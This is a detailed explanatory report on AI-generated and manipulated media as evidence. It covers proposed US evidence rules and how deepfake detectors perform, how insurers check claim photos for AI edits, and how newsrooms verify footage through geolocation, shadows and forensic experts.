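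WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reported in 2025 that Maura Grossman, who helped write the first version of Rule 901(c), saw no major legal problem because a judge, not a jury, watched the video. Lang's reaction is a reason to doubt that judges are much harder to sway than jurors. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales says she is ready to read the same words aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. The ruling restricts how a family may present what it believes the victim would have said, but doesn't stop the family from saying it.

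### Draft Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers called an expert, so the judge could examine the method. In federal court, Rule 702 similarly requires judges to check the methods of any expert who relies on AI. But a party may try to avoid this check by not calling an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who only pressed the button and doesn't know how the system works.

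The committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. Of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the rule was premature or the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

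Some critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, argued that the rule would let in more of the unreliable testimony it was meant to control. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that parties can already try to offer AI evidence without an expert, but a rule that describes a way to do so could still lead more lawyers to try.

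The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new text covers products of "artificial intelligence" and would require the party offering one to give reasonable notice. That party would have to establish that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. It would ordinarily have to provide an expert to show this, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The committee did not choose a version that always required an expert to establish reliability, or a stricter one that also required the expert to testify at trial. Facts that courts already accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps, would be exempt.

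The Justice Department would rather have no rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that judges can already demand an expert and that the problem has not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders are already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that reads the copy and infers who knows whom. Prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and defenders would often benefit, so neither side is a neutral source on how common the problem is.

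The committee decided to discuss the new text at the October meeting, alongside draft Rule 901(c), instead of publishing it. The new text doesn't seem to have advanced since. Neither it nor Rule 901(c) could take effect before December 2029.

### A detector's score as evidence

In the warehouse case, the company says that the worker's video of her supervisor is a deepfake. Suppose a paralegal uploads the video to a commercial detector, and the company offers the resulting printout, which reads "86% fake", through the paralegal's testimony. The revised draft would apply because the score takes the place of an expert's opinion.

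| Requirement | What the company would have to show | The problem with a bare printout |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the jury | What 86% means, and that it concerns the disputed words | Jurors may take it for an 86% chance that the video is fake |
| Sufficient facts or data | That the file was good enough to test and the training data suited it | The paralegal may have uploaded a compressed copy |
| Reliable principles and methods | Error rates on similar recordings, ideally from independent tests | A vendor's overall accuracy figure may come from very different files |
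| Reliable application | The version, settings and cutoff used, and any other detectors tried | One printout doesn't reveal four other tools that found nothing |

Under the committee's note, judges would also ask whether anyone can reproduce the result and whether the opposing party can access the system. A vendor that replaces its model every few months, or denies outside researchers access to it, might fail on either point.

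The company would need to know how often the detector flags genuine recordings and how often it misses fakes, both measured at the cutoff the company used. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag points to a fake, is the share of fakes flagged divided by the share of genuine recordings flagged. In the 2025 test by Lin and colleagues, AI or Not flagged 83% of the fake videos and 59% of the genuine ones, so a flag was only 1.4 times as common among fakes. Hive Moderation flagged 34% of the fakes and 9% of the genuine videos, a ratio of about 3.6.

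The worker might offer a clean result from Hive to show that her video is real. But Hive passed 66% of the fakes as well as 91% of the genuine videos, so a clean result is only about 1.4 times as likely for a genuine video as for a fake. If an expert reports this ratio, the jury still has to combine it with the badge records and the testimony.

Hive's figure for genuine videos also comes from a small test. Its detector flagged three of 32, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 25%. A detector that flagged none of the 32 could still have a true rate of 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 genuine recordings with no false alarms.

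The company could do this properly if it had the money. It doesn't know which generator the worker might have used, so it can't be sure how many fakes the detector would miss. But the false-alarm rate depends only on genuine recordings, so the company could estimate it by filming 300 real conversations on the same model of phone and compressing them in the same way.

Few vendors' published figures are likely to satisfy all this. Capra told the committee in May that even the companies that build AI tools can't find a reliable way to detect fabrications. An examiner has a better chance if she uses the detector to find a suspicious area and then explains what is wrong with the shadows or the grain. Jurors can follow her reasoning, and the worker's lawyer can cross-examine her.

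Even if the jury never sees the score, the company could show the judge the printout to help meet the first step of draft Rule 901(c). If the judge agreed that the company had met that step, the worker could have to prove that her video is genuine, even though the tool was too unreliable for the jury.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use an older rule to close a gap in evidence law. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article. He thinks that the existing rules can mostly cope with forgeries and with experts who use AI, but that nothing squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

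The hearsay rule generally bars a witness from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it is true. The federal definition covers only statements by people, but Bellin would extend it to statements by AI. Under that change, the officer couldn't repeat ChatGPT's conclusion, just as he couldn't repeat a stranger's accusation. Hearsay rules have many exceptions, so some AI statements would still be admissible.

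In the warehouse case, the proposal would exclude the paralegal's printout by default, because the company is offering it to prove that the video is fake. The company could try the exception for routine business records, which might suit an insurer that screens every claim but would be hard to apply to a single test run for a lawsuit. It could also use the residual exception, which requires sufficient guarantees that a statement is trustworthy, but the judge would still have to ask about error rates.

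The committee doubts that hearsay law fits AI evidence, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program. Bellin calls the framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting good AI evidence from bad, and courts admit plenty of hearsay without cross-examination. But several of the exceptions that allow this rest on assumptions about people, such as that someone in shock has no time to make up a lie, and a detector's mistakes have nothing to do with honesty.

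Bellin's rule would be simpler to apply to a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime, because a judge could exclude it without studying the software. Rule 707 is better suited to detectors because it focuses the judge on the evidence about their accuracy. Either approach needs a workable definition of AI, since few people would want to treat a thermometer reading as hearsay.

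## How do insurers check the evidence behind a claim?

Few insurance claims reach a judge, so nobody applies the rules of evidence to most of the photographs insurers rely on. A claims handler or a program looks at the pictures and decides whether to pay. Insurers publish large totals for the fraud they catch, but none seems to have published how much of it involved AI.

### From the photograph to the payment

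Suppose a driver scrapes his car along a pillar in a car park and uses his phone to claim on his own policy. He enters the time and place, describes what happened and uploads photos of the dented door. Software estimates the repair cost from the photos and compares the claim with his policy and earlier claims. A small, ordinary claim may go straight to payment. Others go to a handler, who can ask questions, send an engineer or refer the file to the insurer's fraud investigators.

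The driver could use AI to add damage to his photos before uploading them, or send a forged repair invoice later. A stranger could also claim against him. In June, Allianz UK (2026) warned that fraudsters were taking pictures that owners had posted online with the number plate visible and using AI to add damage. Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis* describes a case in which someone copied a photo of a van from a company's social media page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened.

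People inside the claims process can cheat too. *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), an audit of the evidence by the technology vendor VentaVid, cites an appraiser who used the same photograph in 170 claims over two years. Insurers paid more than $1 million on those claims.

The form of payment also affects the risk. If the insurer sends the car to a garage it works with, a mechanic will see that the door isn't dented. If the insurer pays cash, it may never inspect the car.

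### Why insurers stopped looking at the car

According to figures that VentaVid collected, an appraiser who travels to each car completes three or four inspections a day, while one working from photos completes 15 to 20. By 2017 the American insurer Allstate was inspecting about half of all drivable cars from customers' photos. Its handling time fell from 5–7 days to 24 hours, and it replaced more than 500 field adjuster jobs. In 2025, US insurers used photo estimates for 26.4% of repairable motor claims.

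Honest customers got their money sooner without a visit, but a visit had confirmed that the damage was on that car, in that place, on that day. VentaVid found no published estimate of what insurers lost by giving up this check.

A check saves money when it costs less than the share of claims that are fake multiplied by the average payout. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average claim is £1,500 and that an engineer's visit costs £100 and always exposes a fake. Visits then save money only if more than one claim in 15 is fake. If one in 100 is fake, visiting 10,000 cars costs £1 million and saves £150,000 in payouts. A £15 video call that worked equally well would break even at one fake in 100. For a £15,000 claim, a visit breaks even at one fake in 150, so it makes sense for insurers to send engineers mainly to expensive cars.

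A detector can help choose which cars to visit. In the earlier base-rate example, a flag from a detector that is right 90% of the time raises the chance of a fake from 1% to about 8%. The expected saving from visiting a flagged car is about £125, slightly more than the visit costs.

### What each check catches

The cheapest check is to read the photo's metadata. A time stamp from before the accident is a good reason to question the claim, and insurers have refused claims after finding one. But honest customers can lose metadata unintentionally, and forgers can edit it.

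Insurers also look for pictures they have seen before. VentaVid's best measurement on real claims is a 2023 study of 768,000 images by Verisk, a company that sells claims data and image checks. It found 1,967 duplicates, or 0.26%, and one photo appeared in 44 claims. Verisk did not publish how it chose the images. The study counted reuse, so it doesn't show how many images were edited or generated. The check will miss generated pictures if each claim uses a new one. It also depends on competitors sharing images, and in a survey by Verisk (2026) only 27% of insurers thought the industry's sharing was strong and highly effective.

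That survey asked 300 American claims professionals, all managers or above, about their methods. Some 65% said their companies used detection tools from outside vendors and 58% said they used general consumer tools, with more than one answer allowed. As main difficulties, 38% cited too many missed fakes and 35% cited too many false alarms. Verisk sells such tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate their faults.

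In *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy Milliman, people judged whether photos of damaged cars were real or AI-manipulated. Even experienced professionals were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The test compared younger with older people, and people with and without experience, according to *AI*, the Dutch Association of Insurers' interview with a Milliman partner. The 50% figure doesn't separate fakes that people accepted from genuine photos they rejected, and Milliman published it without a sample size. The participants also had only the picture, whereas a claims handler has the rest of the claim. Still, the result fits the poor results of other tests of human viewers. By contrast, 58% of the insurers Verisk surveyed were "very confident" that they could detect edits to real photos.

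Handlers are more likely to catch a fake if they check whether the damage fits the accident. Verisk's *Spotting Deepfakes 101* tells them to look for damage that doesn't match the point of impact, or that skips part of the car, such as the wheel well. The guide also mentions extra fingers and limbs. Better generators make fewer of those mistakes, but they may still put the damage from hitting a pillar in the wrong place on the car.

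Some insurers ask customers to take the photos inside an app. The vendor Bdeo describes apps that require photos taken on the spot and verify the time and GPS location. This stops people from uploading a picture they have already edited but, like content credentials, it doesn't stop them from photographing a screen or an old dent. A live video call, one of the methods Debevoise lists, is harder to cheat because the adjuster can tell the customer to walk round the car or zoom in on a particular panel. The firm also suggests asking for the original files, or for several photos from different angles with an object in them to show scale.

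Physical inspection catches most of this, and also finds damage that honest customers miss. Claims Magazine's *Visual AI risks missing the damage that matters in motor claims* (2026) reports that Laird, an engineering firm, analysed more than 250,000 supplementary damage assessments and found that images could not reliably reveal some faults that change the repair cost or make a car unsafe. Laird has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells engineering assessments, but a photo of a door seems unlikely to show a bent part behind it.

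Insurers can also compare the claim with records the claimant doesn't control. Zurich's head of claims fraud in the UK has described fraudsters who copy pictures of written-off cars from salvage websites and replace the number plate. The damage in those pictures is real, so a detector may find little evidence of editing, but the car's model, colour or salvage record may reveal the fraud. Some cars also record the speed and force of a collision, though a scrape in a car park may be too gentle to trigger the recorder. Some policies pay on data alone, without any photograph.

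The image checks don't help when fraudsters stage a real collision. Allianz UK (2026) reported an 84% rise in staged accidents in 2025. Recordings can help insurers expose this kind of fraud. Aviva (2026) describes a case in which fraudsters deliberately caused a crash and claimed £470,000, but video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene.

*When images lie*, from the German insurers' association GDV, advises checking whether the pictures, invoices, dates and story fit together, and cautions that one suspicious detail doesn't prove fraud. Screening can flag a large share of claims. In Italy, 613,728 of about 2.5 million motor liability claims in 2024 carried at least one risk indicator, according to insurance regulator figures cited by VentaVid. Insurers investigated 292,170 of them and filed 2,938 criminal complaints. In the Netherlands, 34% of the investigations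 that insurers opened in 2022 proved fraud. The rest must have included many honest customers and some fraudsters who weren't caught.

### What the fraud totals count

Aviva, one of Britain's largest insurers, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. The total covers every kind of claims fraud, including exaggerated injuries. It can't be compared with earlier totals because it is the first to include Direct Line, which Aviva bought in July 2025. Aviva said it was seeing more claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, but did not say how many.

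Other reports have blurred this distinction. *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an AI-written summary on a website run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says fraudsters used AI tools, "leading to over £230 million in fraudulent insurance claims". Aviva's own release doesn't support that.

At Admiral, another British insurer, detected fraud rose 71%, from £50.9 million in 2024 to £86.8 million in 2025. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) links the rise to customers exaggerating claims and to better detection, and says AI-manipulated images also contributed. Only one of its five examples of misleading pictures is explicitly an AI edit, in which someone used a filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Two others were made with Photoshop, and another used photos of damaged luggage taken from the internet.

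The Association of British Insurers (ABI) publishes the industry total for detected fraud. Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims* reports that the value of detected fraud rose 14% in 2025, while the number of fraudulent claims fell 2.7% to 93,900. These changes are measured from revised 2024 figures of £1.18 billion and, as the 2.7% fall implies, about 96,500 claims. ABI's *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* originally gave £1.16 billion and 98,400 claims for that year.

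Zurich's UK business found £109.3 million of fraud in 4,359 claims over 12 months (Simms, 2026, *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims*). That is an average of about £25,000 per claim.

| Source | Period | Claims or cases | Value | Average | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 | Claims that insurers concluded were fraudulent |
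| Aviva | 2025 | 18,400 | £233 million | £12,700 | Suspect claims, including Direct Line's |
| Admiral | 2025 | Not given | £86.8 million | Unknown | Detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | 34,200 | £174 million | £5,100 | Fraud "cases", including at least one seller of fake policies |
| Zurich UK | 12 months to late 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3 million | £25,100 | Casualty, motor and property claims |

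VentaVid explains that the ABI counts a claim as fraud if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not fraudulent and there was an outcome such as a refusal or an admission. A court doesn't have to agree. The ABI values the claim at the amount the customer asked for, which may be more than the insurer would have paid. If the driver with the dented door inflated a genuine £1,800 loss to £2,600 and the insurer refused the whole claim, the ABI's total would presumably rise by £2,600.

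The ABI figures are only weak evidence of AI's effect on fraud. Easier forgery should produce many small false claims, but the number of detected claims fell and their average value rose. Either AI has not yet changed much, or insurers are missing the small fakes. Travel insurance is the exception, with detected cases up 85% to 4,500 and an average value of about £1,900. Travel claims often depend on receipts and medical notes that are easy to fake, but better checking could also explain the rise.

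Vendors' figures are less reliable. VentaVid reviewed 18 countries' insurance markets and found no published measurement of how many claim photos were AI-generated or manipulated. It also found no data behind the popular statement that 20 to 30% of claims contain AI-altered media. The "300% rise in deepfake claims" came from an Allianz figure for 2022/23 that counted cases involving ordinary photo-editing apps. SAS's *Can you spot the fake claim?* puts the average fake claim at £84,000, nearly six times the ABI's figure, and attributes that number to the payments company Adyen. VentaVid is a vendor too, but it explains where each number came from, so readers can check its work.

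### Who has to prove fraud?

In England, a customer has to prove that something covered by the policy caused the loss. An insurer that refuses the claim as fraudulent has to prove the fraud. Both must meet the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. Judges want convincing evidence before they find someone dishonest, but the House of Lords held in *Re B* (2008) that the standard doesn't rise for serious allegations. An insurer can also argue that the customer's photos don't prove the damage, without accusing anyone of fraud.

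Under section 12 of the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer doesn't have to pay a policyholder's fraudulent claim and can recover anything it has already paid on it. It can also give notice that it is treating the policy as having ended when the fraudulent act took place, and keep the premiums. It must still pay for genuine losses from before that date.

A policyholder who lies about part of a claim loses the honest part too. In *Galloway v Guardian Royal Exchange*, which the Court of Appeal decided in the 1990s, a man had lost about £16,000 of property in a real burglary. He added a false claim for a £2,000 computer and recovered nothing. Aviva says that it rejects an entire home insurance claim when it finds that the customer has exaggerated it.

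But the Act doesn't define a fraudulent claim, and in July 2016 the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning in *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling*. Water had flooded a cargo ship's engine room, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. To get the money sooner, the ship's managers told the insurers that the crew had heard an alarm and ignored it because the ship was rolling in bad weather. They had no good basis for saying this, and the statement turned out not to matter because the policy covered the flood whether or not the alarm had sounded.

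The lower courts had rejected the whole claim, but the Supreme Court reversed them four to one. It held that a "collateral lie" doesn't defeat a claim if the insurer would have owed the same money without it. A court decides this on the facts it eventually finds, even if the lie seemed important when the policyholder told it. The majority thought it disproportionate to take away millions of euros that the insurers owed anyway. Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the harsher rule gave people a useful reason to be honest with insurers.

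The same test applies to a doctored photo. Suppose that the pillar did £1,800 of damage to the driver's door.

| What the driver does | Does it change what the insurer owes? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpens a blurry photo of the real dent | No | He gets £1,800, and may not have lied at all |
| Loses his photos, generates a picture of the same dent and says it is real | No | He is owed £1,800 if he can prove the damage another way |
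| Adds a broken headlamp and claims £2,600 | Yes | He gets nothing, not even the £1,800 |
| Changes the date on a real photo because the accident happened before his cover began | Yes | He gets nothing |

Editing photos of real damage may be common. In Verisk's survey of 1,000 American consumers, 41% thought it was acceptable to repair a blurry or damaged photo so that damage was visible. Only 15% said the same about exaggerating the damage, and 13% about creating a photo of damage that never happened. A detector might flag all of these pictures, but that wouldn't show whether the customer had asked for too much money.

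*Versloot* gives the driver in the second row less protection than it seems to. He still has to prove that the dent existed, and a judge who knows he faked one picture may not believe his account. An engineer can settle the question if the car is unrepaired, but otherwise the driver may need the garage's records. *Versloot* may not help him under American law. In *Fine v. Bellefonte* (1984), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a lie can void a policy if it was relevant to the insurer's investigation at the time, even if the truth turns out to be harmless.

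Section 12 deals with policyholders. The fraudster who faked damage to the van had no contract with the insurer, so the section doesn't cover him. Like anyone suing another driver, he would have to prove that the damage happened, and the insurer could defend the case by showing that the picture was fake.

### Honest customers who are wrongly flagged

In the same Verisk survey, consumers' top two worries about AI fraud in insurance were higher premiums (42%) and having a legitimate claim refused because of a mistaken flag (36%). No insurer seems to publish how often such refusals happen. The ABI's fraud total would hide them, because it can include claims that insurers refused after wrongly concluding the customer was lying.

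A customer wrongly judged to be a fraudster can lose more than one payment. Jon Radford of the Insurance Fraud Bureau, an industry body, said in Admiral's release that people who are caught face an entry on the Insurance Fraud Register, which makes it "extremely difficult to get insurance in the future". The wrongly judged customer would be listed in the same way as a real fraudster.

A British customer should first ask what the insurer thinks is wrong, then send the original photo files and offer the car for inspection. If that fails, he can make a formal complaint, which the insurer normally has eight weeks to answer. He can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually within six months of the insurer's final answer. The ombudsman can order the insurer to pay the claim and compensate him, and the decision binds the insurer if he accepts it. He can also sue. Someone claiming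 against another driver's insurer generally can't use the ombudsman, so their next step after a refusal is usually court.

Delaying a payment can hurt a customer as much as refusing it. Since 2017, section 13A of the Insurance Act has required insurers to pay within a reasonable time, which includes time to investigate. An insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim doesn't break this rule just by withholding payment during the dispute. A detector's flag may justify a short investigation, but months of delay would be hard to defend if the customer had offered to show the car and the insurer had not looked at it.

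British regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how insurers treat customers, requires them to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. It said in 2025 that it did not plan to write separate rules for AI. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, if a program alone makes a decision that significantly affects a customer, the insurer must tell the customer about it and let them challenge it and ask for a person to review it. These duties don't apply if a handler is meaningfully involved in the decision, but a handler who approves every refusal the software suggests wouldn't count.

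The EU's AI Act treats AI that sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not software that screens motor claims. In August 2025 the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI systems outside the high-risk category. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records, be able to explain results and have people oversee the software, in proportion to the risk. The opinion interprets existing insurance law and gives customers no new right to see a detector's score or error rate.

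## How do newsrooms decide whether footage is real?

An editor who finds a clip of an explosion online usually can't visit the scene and may not know who filmed it. Many newsrooms pass such clips to a verification desk, a team that compares them with public sources such as satellite images, maps and older posts. Journalists call this open-source verification. It is very good at showing where a real clip was filmed, but less good at showing that a clip isn't synthetic.

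### Where and when

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an explosion wrecked a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Videos of the aftermath soon spread. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), a reporter explains how to check one.

The reporter began by looking for the first upload. Reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex, using screenshots from several points in the video, found no copy older than 28 February. An older copy would have proved that the video showed something else.

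A newsroom also tries to reach the person who filmed the footage. That person can send the original file and describe the minutes before and after, and may have other shots of the scene. Someone who only reposted the clip can't provide any of this. In a war, contact may be impossible or may put the person who filmed in danger.

The reporter then had to locate the school. A source said it was on Resalat Boulevard, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The reporter spent about half an hour following the street on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for a building with the same outline and large trees. Two other researchers independently found the same coordinates.

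Checking the location also discredited an image posted by accounts that blamed a failed Iranian rocket. The image, which supposedly showed the rocket's launch, came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away, and included snow-capped mountains that aren't visible from Minab.

An analyst who knows where and on what date a clip was filmed can work out the time of day from the shadows, because their length depends on the sun's height. In Minab on 28 February, the sun reaches about 55 degrees at midday, and an eight-metre power pole casts a 5.6-metre shadow. If the pole's shadow in a clip is 11.4 metres long, the sun is at 35 degrees, which happens nearly three hours before and after midday. The shadow points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon.

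Shadows can't fix the date, because the sun follows almost the same path in mid-October as on the claimed date, and repeats it every year. An analyst can rule out some days by comparing rain, snow or cloud in the footage with weather records, and can rule out years by comparing the site with older satellite images. NPR (2026) found that an airstrip opposite the Minab base disappeared in 2024, so a clip that shows the airstrip must have been filmed before then.

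### The missile video from Minab

On 7 March President Trump said that Iran was responsible for the school strike. The next day the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video of a missile hitting the compound beside the school. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works with news organisations, was the first to analyse the video. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) interviewed Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzales, about how it analysed the video for their article *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*.

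The researchers compared by eye the trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images and concluded that the camera was pointing towards the school. They used the shadows to estimate the time of day and checked it against the time of the strikes. They then looked for signs that someone had generated or altered the video with AI, and found none. They identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Japan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have Tomahawks too, but the United States was the only country fighting in the war that had them.

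The Associated Press separately worked out where the video was filmed. Frankel (2026) reported that its journalists matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles to satellite images, and that smoke was already rising from near the school when the missile hit.

So the video doesn't show the strike on the school itself. Gonzales's team thought the same attack had probably hit both places. Later in March, Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* verified two more videos, which Iran's foreign ministry had released. One shows missiles hitting the area around the school, and the shadows pointed to a gap in time between strikes.

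Bellingcat and the AP agree on where the clip was filmed, so it is very unlikely that either got the location wrong. Their agreement is weaker evidence against forgery, because both examined the same file, which came from one side in the war. Evidence from other sources is more convincing. Three days before the clip appeared, the *New York Times* had already concluded from satellite images, social media posts and other videos that a precision strike had damaged the school during attacks on the base, and that American forces had probably carried out the strike.

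### When there is no earlier copy

A reverse image search can't show that a newly generated video is fake, because there is no earlier copy to find. A fake made on 28 February would also have passed the Minab reporter's first check.

Searching for the originals of recycled clips helps less when more of the false clips are synthetic, because the search doesn't catch synthetic ones. In an invented example, a news desk receives 100 genuine clips and 100 false ones, and its searches find the original of 80% of recycled clips. If all the false clips are recycled, 20 get through, and one in six of the remaining clips is false. If 60 of the false clips are synthetic, the search removes only 32 of the other 40, so 68 get through and about 40% of the remaining clips are false.

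Newsrooms can still catch a scene that a generator invented from a text description by matching landmarks, because the walls and power poles won't match those on a particular street in Minab. But some generators can animate a real photograph, so a forger can start with one of that street. Every landmark will then match, but this shows only that the original photograph was taken there.

Other people's footage of the same event is harder to fake. A missile strike in a town leaves damage that satellites photograph, and several people may film the strike from different angles. A forger would have to make all of these images agree. A leaked phone call has no landmarks or shadows and usually no second recording, so open-source methods help much less with it.

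Detectors have a limited role in verifying footage. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises reporters that a detector could be a great starting point alongside reverse searches, geolocation and shadow analysis, but that its results need interpretation and can easily mislead. That seems right, given how poorly detectors do on new generators. For the same reason, the absence of AI traces in the Minab video added little to the satellite match. Asking a chatbot whether footage is real is even less reliable, as NewsGuard's test with Sora videos showed.

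### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Journalists who can't tell whether a recording is real can send it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights group WITNESS set up in March 2023. The force passes suspicious recordings from reporters, fact-checkers and human rights groups to forensic specialists. In roughly its first two years, 64% of its cases were audio, 31% video and 5% images.

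According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of these cases. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. The overview doesn't give the number of cases. The failure rate is probably lower for ordinary clips, since people have little reason to send in a recording they can check themselves.

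Poor quality often prevents experts from judging whether a recording is real. *TRIED*, a paper by anlen and Wojciak on how to evaluate detectors, reports that some experts declined to analyse recordings that were too degraded. One case was a low-quality video that purportedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Another was a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, on which detection tools failed because radio uses different frequencies from their training recordings.

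*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a low-resolution video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture at peace talks. Experts couldn't reach a conclusion about whether it was real. They also received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran that somebody had filmed from a monitor playing security footage. Many detectors look for flaws in faces, so they are of little use on explosions and fires.

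Detectors also raised false alarms. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video used as evidence in a case against protesters. The experts traced the flag to blurred sections and a red circle added to point out a detail. In Bolivia, a Spanish linguist's analysis of rhythm and grammar helped confirm that a leaked recording of the former president Evo Morales was authentic, though the experts had only a recording of the audio playing on another device.

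Verification often means confirming that a recording is genuine. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) estimates that about a third of the cases the group receives are authentic media that politicians or confused audiences have called AI. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate disowned a genuine video of his own campaign speech. Experts confirmed that it was real but found it hard to explain why to the public, because they had no visible mistake to point to, as they might with a fake.

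### A broadcast fake and a disowned original

On 15 February 2026 *heute journal*, the evening news programme of the German public broadcaster ZDF, showed a report about raids by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. One clip showed supposed ICE officers separating a mother from her children. According to heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco*, this clip carried the visible watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Another clip was real but showed the 2022 arrest of a Florida teenager who had threatened a school shooting.

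Reading the watermark would have been enough to identify the AI clip, and a reverse image search might well have found the arrest, so no detector was necessary. The presenter had even warned viewers that not all the ICE videos circulating online were real.

ZDF handled the correction badly at first. It blamed a "technical error", and the edited version online mentioned only a change for editorial reasons, as heise online's *ZDF* reported. Two days after the broadcast the news director apologised on air, and ZDF announced that it would retrain staff on using AI material. On the Friday it recalled the correspondent from New York. AFP's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026) quotes the editor-in-chief as saying that the credibility of ZDF's reporting was at stake.

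Other broadcasters besides ZDF have made such mistakes. In March 2025 the Taiwanese channel Minshi News aired AI footage of the Myanmar earthquake, then removed it and apologised (OECD, *AI-Generated Footage Error in Myanmar Earthquake News*, 2025). In January 2026 the American channel MS NOW used a portrait of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had killed in Minnesota, altered with AI to make him look more attractive. It corrected this quietly, according to OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026). Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* cites a detection company's figure that traditional and news media account for under 1% of deepfake distribution, but that figure can include only the fakes that somebody noticed.

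The opposite error nearly happened with a video of the White House. Around 1 September 2025, the Instagram account Washingtonianprobs posted a video of someone dropping a black bag, and then a long white object, from an upstairs window. When reporters asked the White House about it, an official told Bennett that it was a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*).

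Hours later Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, because the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Hany Farid examined the clip and found the shadows, waving flags and building consistent with a real recording. In a CNN report that the California station KION carried, two people familiar with the matter linked the video to renovation work.

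The video was almost certainly genuine. The building's staff had explained what it showed before anyone had a reason to deny it, which is better evidence than Farid's analysis. A newsroom that relied on Trump's denial alone would have rejected a real recording.

### Does crying fake work?

Schiff and colleagues measured what a politician gains by calling a true story fake. Their experiments ran from February 2021 to November 2022 with 15,287 people. They randomly assigned each participant one of four real scandals, all involving embarrassing remarks by politicians who were no longer active. In two of the five studies, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript.

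In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response, and others saw the politician claim that the story was fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

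The table gives the gain over no response in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 would lift a typical participant above about 58% of those who saw no response.

| Version of the claim | Text, four studies combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.17 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
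| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician after reading the transcript fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The researchers couldn't say why blaming opponents worked against video only in 2022. The 2022 study took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and more people had heard of deepfakes by then.

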